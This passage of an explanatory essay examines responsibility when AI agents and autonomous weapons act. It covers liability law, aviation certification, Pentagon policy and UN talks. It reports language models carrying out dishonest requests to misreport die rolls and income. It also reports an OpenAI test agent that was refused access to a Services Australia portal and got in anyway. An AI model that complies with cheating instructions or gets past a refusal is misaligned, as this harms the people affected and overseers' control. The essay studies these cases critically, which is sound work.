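Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language, for other people and for language models. In the die task, there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. But the four models carried out about 95% of the requests for full cheating, while human agents carried out only about 25–40%, even though refusing cost them money.

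A second task involved declaring income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. People intended machines to declare 83% of income and human agents to declare 85%. The models complied with about 60% of the requests to declare nothing, still well above the rate for human agents.

Warnings helped, but a general reminder about honesty was less effective than a direct ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. This is inconvenient for developers, who can't write a specific ban for every task. The four models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones might refuse more often. However, the oldest of the four responded best to the warnings, so newer models won't necessarily be safer.

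The refund shop can apply this by giving its agent written rules. A manager who tells an agent to "cut refunds by a fifth" hasn't told it to turn away people who are owed money, but that may be the easiest way to reach the target. She would have to think harder before writing "refuse valid claims from customers who don't complain". A written rule makes her responsible for the method as well as the goal, and an auditor can read it.

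### An OpenAI agent in Medicare's files

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent exceeded its authority while researching public spending on medicine. OpenAI had given it the task while testing an unreleased model. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then turned to a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

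Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports on an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare web portal that researchers use for aggregated figures. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agent was refused some information and got in anyway. It opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, and Marles called the impact relatively minor.

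OpenAI had authorised the agent to do the research, but the agent also needed permission to access the files, which only Services Australia could give. Similarly, Perplexity's shopping agent needed more than its customers' permission to enter Amazon accounts. The refusal was clear evidence that Services Australia had not given permission, and an agent with a suitable escalation rule would have stopped and reported the refusal.

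OpenAI discovered the breach during a review of billions of past test and training runs, and had documented it by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The agency took the website offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

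Logs are useful only if someone reads them in time. The evidence of this breach had existed since June, but reading logs at this scale is a large job. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search its records for similar incidents and had notified over 100 organisations worldwide. An automatic alert for any agent that kept going after a refusal might have exposed the breach much sooner.

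Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared for the company at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and called its response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, and promised that it would notify those affected immediately in future. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have found the breach by itself.

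An apology settles only part of the question of responsibility. A government taskforce was to consider whether anyone had committed a crime, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A crime may be hard to prove, because Australian offences of unauthorised access generally depend on what a person intended and knew, and OpenAI says its model acted in ways the company did not intend.

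Rules on reporting would be easier to enforce. Fortune (2026) reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose another incident. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. A 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have expired two weeks before OpenAI's email. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

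### Testing before release

If a developer cancels the release of a new model because internal tests show that it doesn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, the developer bears the cost of keeping that risk from the public.

This is how testing should work, but the Medicare breach also happened during an internal test. If a test gives an agent access to the real internet, outsiders can suffer the harm the test is meant to prevent. The test therefore needs its own envelope, with limits that don't depend on the model's good behaviour.

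### Who pays when an agent exceeds its limits

Dykstra notes that an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the surrounding system assigns responsibility. Tomašev and colleagues propose assigning it through "liability firebreaks" in long chains of agents. At set points, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. An agent has no money, so the first option makes sense only if a company agrees to pay for the agent's liabilities.

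Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. For example, if a firm's refund agent publishes a customer's bank details, the firm can't defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own.

The law removes a defence without creating a new right to compensation. The customer still has to prove her case, for example by showing that the firm was careless, and the firm can still dispute causation, point to someone else's fault or argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. The last argument brings back part of Matthias's responsibility gap, but a court can ask whether the firm should have foreseen that kind of harm. After the incidents of 2026, a developer would struggle to claim that it didn't know an agent might ignore a refusal.

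The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further for some victims. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the product's ability to learn after release.

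Most patients or consumers may be unable to prove a defect in an AI, so the directive makes it easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The outcome could therefore depend on the agent's logs.

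The directive leaves out many of the harms that agents are likely to cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. A patient in the EU who fell ill after an AI wrongly renewed her prescription might have a claim. If an agent wrongly refused a shopper a refund, she would not have one, because she lost only money. She would have to rely on her contract with the shop. Even if the breach had happened in Europe, a claim by Services Australia would fail for several reasons, including that OpenAI hadn't put the model on the market.

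Manufacturers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. It could matter a great deal for language models, because their faults are hard to find in advance. But it doesn't cover a defect that a company missed because it skipped a test others knew how to run.

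## Safety-critical decisions in aircraft and weapons

An AI agent that handles refunds can refer uncertain cases to a manager, but the software on a small plane has no such option if the only pilot passes out. Regulators allow some systems to land the plane by themselves in that situation. Few people object to this, but many object to software deciding by itself to kill someone, and some would object however accurate it became.

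Delegation to software in aircraft and weapons can be limited in two ways. One is to allow software to do only what its makers can show it does safely enough. The other is to reserve certain kinds of decisions for people, regardless of test results. Aviation relies mainly on the first approach, while the debate over weapons involves both.

### How reliable an aircraft system has to be

Aviation regulators classify each possible failure by how bad its effects could be. For large aircraft, the acceptable rate usually falls a hundredfold with each step in severity. The limits for small aircraft are less strict.

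| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Testing can't establish that catastrophic failures occur no more than once per billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take over 300 years to fly a billion hours. By the rule of three, the fleet would have to fly for 1,000 years without a catastrophic failure to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence.

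Engineers calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If two independent flight computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Software doesn't wear out like a pump, so regulators require a disciplined development process rather than a comparable failure rate. Developers write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and test that code. The more severe the possible failure, the more thorough this process has to be.

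Machine learning undermines the tracing of requirements to code. If a neural network finds the runway in a camera image, its developers can write the requirement "find the runway", but no particular line of code meets that requirement, because the network learned to do this from example images. In a paper for a regulators' conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) makes the same point about learned systems in general. It adds that they can be sensitive to changes in their surroundings, their data or the model itself.

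A second network doesn't help much if it learned from the same sunny photographs, since both may miss a runway in snow. Let $p$ be the rate at which each network fails per hour and $\beta$ the share of its failures that the other has too. When both are small, the two networks fail together at a rate of about

$$\beta p + p^2$$

If each network fails once in 100,000 hours and they share only 1% of their failures, they fail together about once in 10 million hours. That is 100 times too often for a failure that would be catastrophic.

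A different kind of check works better, such as allowing the aircraft to descend only if its satellite position and a runway database agree with the network. EASA applies similar reasoning to the AI tools that approved aviation organisations use. A tool may not need formal qualification if its output is always fully and independently verified, but it does if people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check.

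### The European levels of AI

EASA sorts AI into four levels by how the system and the person share the work. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the AI does | Who has authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | People make every decision | Sorts old maintenance records |
| 1: Assistance | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | The person decides | Suggests an airport for a diversion |
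| 2: Cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | The person oversees and can intervene | Flies the diversion while the pilot supervises |
| 3: Advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | The system, within limits that people set beforehand | Flies a cargo drone with nobody supervising |

Level 2 covers cooperation, in which the AI helps with a goal the person has set, and collaboration, in which the person and the AI work on a shared goal and can redistribute tasks as the situation changes. The person therefore gives up more authority in collaboration.

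The levels measure how much authority a system has, not how dangerous it is. Even a Level 1 system can kill everyone on board if it suggests the wrong altitude in mountains and the pilot accepts. EASA knows about automation bias, and warns in its paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants regulators to ask whether the human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions.

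EASA's rules for AI in aviation are still proposals. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. That second proposal doesn't seem to be public yet. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that also explores Level 3, including operations where the person is remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August.

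Meanwhile, EASA has applied its earlier guidance through special conditions, which are requirements for an individual certification project. Its 2023 plan for AI listed the approval of advanced automation as an unsolved problem. The new draft is a step towards solving it, but no general European standard yet specifies what would be enough to certify a Level 3 learned system.

### Garmin Autoland

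Software can already take full control of some small aircraft in an emergency. Garmin's Autoland, which regulators first approved in 2020, selects an airport and lands there. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start automatically if the pilot stops responding. It sends air traffic control updates on what it is doing. It appears to use conventional programming, not machine learning.

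On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after taking off from Aspen, Colorado. Garmin's Autoland system landed it safely near Denver. Garmin confirmed that this was the system's first use outside tests and demonstrations, according to AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*.

The operator of a King Air that landed using Garmin Autoland says both pilots stayed conscious and capable throughout, Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane but Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025) reports. Early reports, such as AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, wrongly described the pilots as incapacitated. The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first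 time*. Thurber's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes a statement in which the operator praised their "exceptional judgment".

This wasn't quite the case Autoland exists for, because the pilots could have taken back control and chose not to, which is closer to Level 2 than Level 3. One successful landing is also very little evidence, since at the usual 95% confidence level it rules out only failure rates above 95%. The case for trusting Autoland rests on the testing Garmin did before regulators approved it.

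That testing was feasible because the task is narrow and rarely needed. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours and Autoland fails in one landing out of 1,000. Both would happen together once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, Garmin could demonstrate the landing failure rate with about 3,000 successful landings that resembled real emergencies, rather than three billion hours of flight.

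Whether to use the software also depends on what would happen without it. The refund agent's threshold for acting alone depended on how the burden of asking compared with the harm of a mistake. When the pilot is unconscious and no passenger can fly, waiting for an answer is as bad as a failed landing, so the threshold drops to zero and even a mediocre system would be worth using.

High stakes alone don't rule out delegation. Autoland makes decisions that lives depend on, including where to land, but its aim is fixed, people can test it, and the alternative may be a crash.

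Such a system must also not take over and do harm when the pilots are fine, which is the harder requirement. MCAS, a program on the Boeing 737 MAX, had an even narrower job than Autoland. It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a false activation, so it wrongly rated the failure as less than catastrophic. A narrow task makes good testing possible, but how much testing a system gets depends on that severity rating.

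### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. It doesn't ban these weapons, but it requires their design to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

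The word "appropriate" is open to broad interpretation. The US government has said in UN talks that the right level of human judgement can vary with the weapon and the situation, and that a person needn't approve each target. The judgement can come earlier, when a commander decides to use a certain weapon in a certain place. A ship's captain makes her judgement when she decides to switch on an automatic gun against incoming missiles, because she couldn't approve each shot in the seconds available.

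Other parts of the directive resemble aviation rules. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some systems are exempt from these reviews, such as supervised ones that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, and officials can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

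The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. No later revision seems to be public, but related guidance has changed. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. In the new text, the Pentagon expects a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

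This doesn't contradict the directive, which never required a person to start each attack. It fits less well with a Pentagon official's statement to Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. That practice is stricter than the directive requires, so the Pentagon could drop it without changing the directive. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide any.

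Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that in December the command's planners were working to deadlines.

### Tracking and tracing

Many critics of autonomous weapons use the phrase "meaningful human control", which is vague unless defined. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control.

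- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and must recognise that others can rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Suppose an officer sends a drone to circle over an inhabited valley for two hours and destroy any enemy radar it detects. After forty minutes, the enemy parks a radar beside a clinic. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, so the officer has a strong reason to hold fire. The drone attacks anyway because it reacts only to radar signals. Tracking fails because nothing in the system responds to the clinic's presence.

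Tracing may still succeed. If the officer knew that the drone couldn't recognise a clinic and sent it over the valley anyway, the deaths trace back to her. If her superiors told her only that "it finds radars", she lacked the understanding that tracing requires, although someone higher in the chain of command may have had it.

The table changes the mission in three ways.

| Change | Tracking | Tracing |
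|---|---|---|
| The drone flies for ten minutes over empty desert | Probably succeeds, since little can happen that the drone would need to notice | Succeeds if the officer understands the drone |
| An operator approves each attack but sees only the radar signal | Fails, because she knows no more than the drone | Doubtful |
| A better drone recognises clinics and holds fire, but the officer has no training on it | Succeeds for clinics | Fails for the officer, though a designer might satisfy it |

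The first row shows that meaningful control doesn't always require human approval, and the second shows that approval isn't enough to ensure it. Tracking is a better test than counting the people in the loop, and a commander can often restore it by choosing a smaller area or a shorter time.

But the conditions don't specify how many reasons a system must respond to. A drone that recognises clinics may still miss a radar crew trying to surrender, or a school bus on the next road. People also disagree about the reasons themselves. Two conscientious officers could consider the same radar and clinic and disagree about whether the harm would be excessive, and it isn't clear whose judgement the drone should track.

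### Sparrow's objection

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave a version of the responsibility gap argument for weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007), with a stronger conclusion. He holds that a just war requires someone we can fairly hold responsible for its deaths, because we owe the enemy at least that much respect.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asks who is to blame. The programmers may have warned the military that the machine could choose the wrong targets, and they can't control what it learns later. The commander gave no such order and couldn't predict the choice. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would make no sense. If nobody is responsible, then on Sparrow's premise it is wrong to use the weapon at all.

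One reply is that the commander knew the risk, so she could accept responsibility for the drone just as an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts it for shells that go astray. Sparrow considers this comparison and answers that it becomes less fair as the machine's choices become more its own. His answer is good for the machine he imagines, but much weaker for the drone in the valley. That drone failed to recognise a clinic rather than choosing, in any meaningful sense, to attack one, and somebody sent it there knowing that it could fail.

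War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a careful commander whose well-tested drone makes a rare mistake has probably committed no crime. Her state may owe compensation, but no individual is guilty. The same is true when a pilot bombs the wrong building through an honest error, and few people consider that a reason not to use pilots.

### Dignity and the law of war

Another objection applies even if somebody always accepts the blame. Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine shouldn't have the power of life and death over people. On this view, only somebody who understands what it means to kill and could still show mercy should decide to kill a person. A machine that sorts people into targets and non-targets treats them as objects, even when it sorts them correctly. The objection is to letting a machine make this decision at all, so better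 test results can't remove it.

Critics of the dignity argument reply that most people killed in war already die without anyone considering them individually. A soldier who dies in an artillery barrage received no such consideration, and a soldier killed by someone who hated him hardly died with more dignity. Defenders can answer that somebody at least decided to attack the barrage's target, whereas nobody decided anything about the people a drone finds on its own. This difference is real but can be slight if the gunners were shelling a square on a map. The dignity argument is most convincing against weapons that pick out individual people, for instance by apparent age and sex, and has little force against a gun that shoots down missiles.

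The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot needn't protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of a target. It feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge, and it could record abuses by the soldiers around it. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. If robots would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, requiring humans to make the decisions would lead to avoidable civilian deaths.

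This reply is serious, but it is a prediction that would be much harder to verify than the safety of an aircraft, because a weapon, unlike an aircraft landing in fog, faces people who may try to deceive it. Fighters sometimes disguise themselves as civilians, and an enemy who learns how the weapon recognises targets can change his behaviour, so last year's test results may no longer apply. There is also no set of correct answers for testing judgements about whether civilian harm is excessive. Fatal mistakes have happened even with fairly simple targets. In 2003, highly automated US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American jet in Iraq, killing three airmen, while operators were supervising.

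At present, both ways of drawing the line count against weapons that find and attack people on their own. They would lead to different conclusions only if somebody built the machine Arkin describes and proved that it worked. The case for a ban would then depend on dignity and responsibility alone, and its supporters would have to accept that a ban might result in more civilian deaths.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

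A dispute over who sets such limits reached the US courts in 2026. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its model Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. When negotiations broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a designation that excludes its models from the department's systems and contract work. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

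According to PJ Media's opinion piece *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), Anthropic argued that current frontier models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. Unlike Heyns's argument, this one would no longer hold if someone showed that a model was reliable enough.

The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful missions its software would perform, and argued that it couldn't depend on a model that might refuse. Claude had declined some tasks from government users, and the Pentagon and the supplier had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, later said that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command".

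The Pentagon and its supplier were closer on current practice than this suggests, since the Pentagon says that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. They disagreed about who could permit it to do so later. The Pentagon is right that a commander must know in advance what her software will do, because people could die if it refuses a task during an operation. That is a good reason to buy different software, but less obviously a reason to label the supplier a security risk, and judges have disagreed about that.

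On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic in a case about broader restrictions, under a law that focuses on sabotage and other hostile acts. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under a different law. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* summarises the opinions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training the model, so the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wanted to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

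These rulings are about procurement. They don't decide whether fully autonomous weapons are lawful, or whether Claude could safely control one.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would discourage AI companies from adopting safeguards. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court didn't seem to have decided by early December, so both rulings stood.

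### The UN talks in November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules.

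The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed committing to one, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision.

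The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Campaigners saw it as another two-year delay. Both descriptions are fair. The convention has now given the experts a mandate to develop a text, which it had never done in this form, but nothing obliges the states that make most of these weapons to accept it.

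The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, regretted the outcome and repeated its own proposal. The proposal would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict and those that directly target human beings, and would restrict the rest. Only the first ban depends on what people can verify, since the second prohibits a kind of act. A missile defence gun could fall outside both bans. The drone in the valley doesn't target people directly, so its legality would depend on how predictable it was and on restrictions such as where and for how long it could fly.

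The Red Cross also pointed out that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed negotiations. The Assembly doesn't need consensus, so those states could try to write a treaty outside the convention, as others did for landmines in the 1990s. Such a treaty wouldn't bind countries that refused to join, and the United States and Russia never joined the one on landmines.
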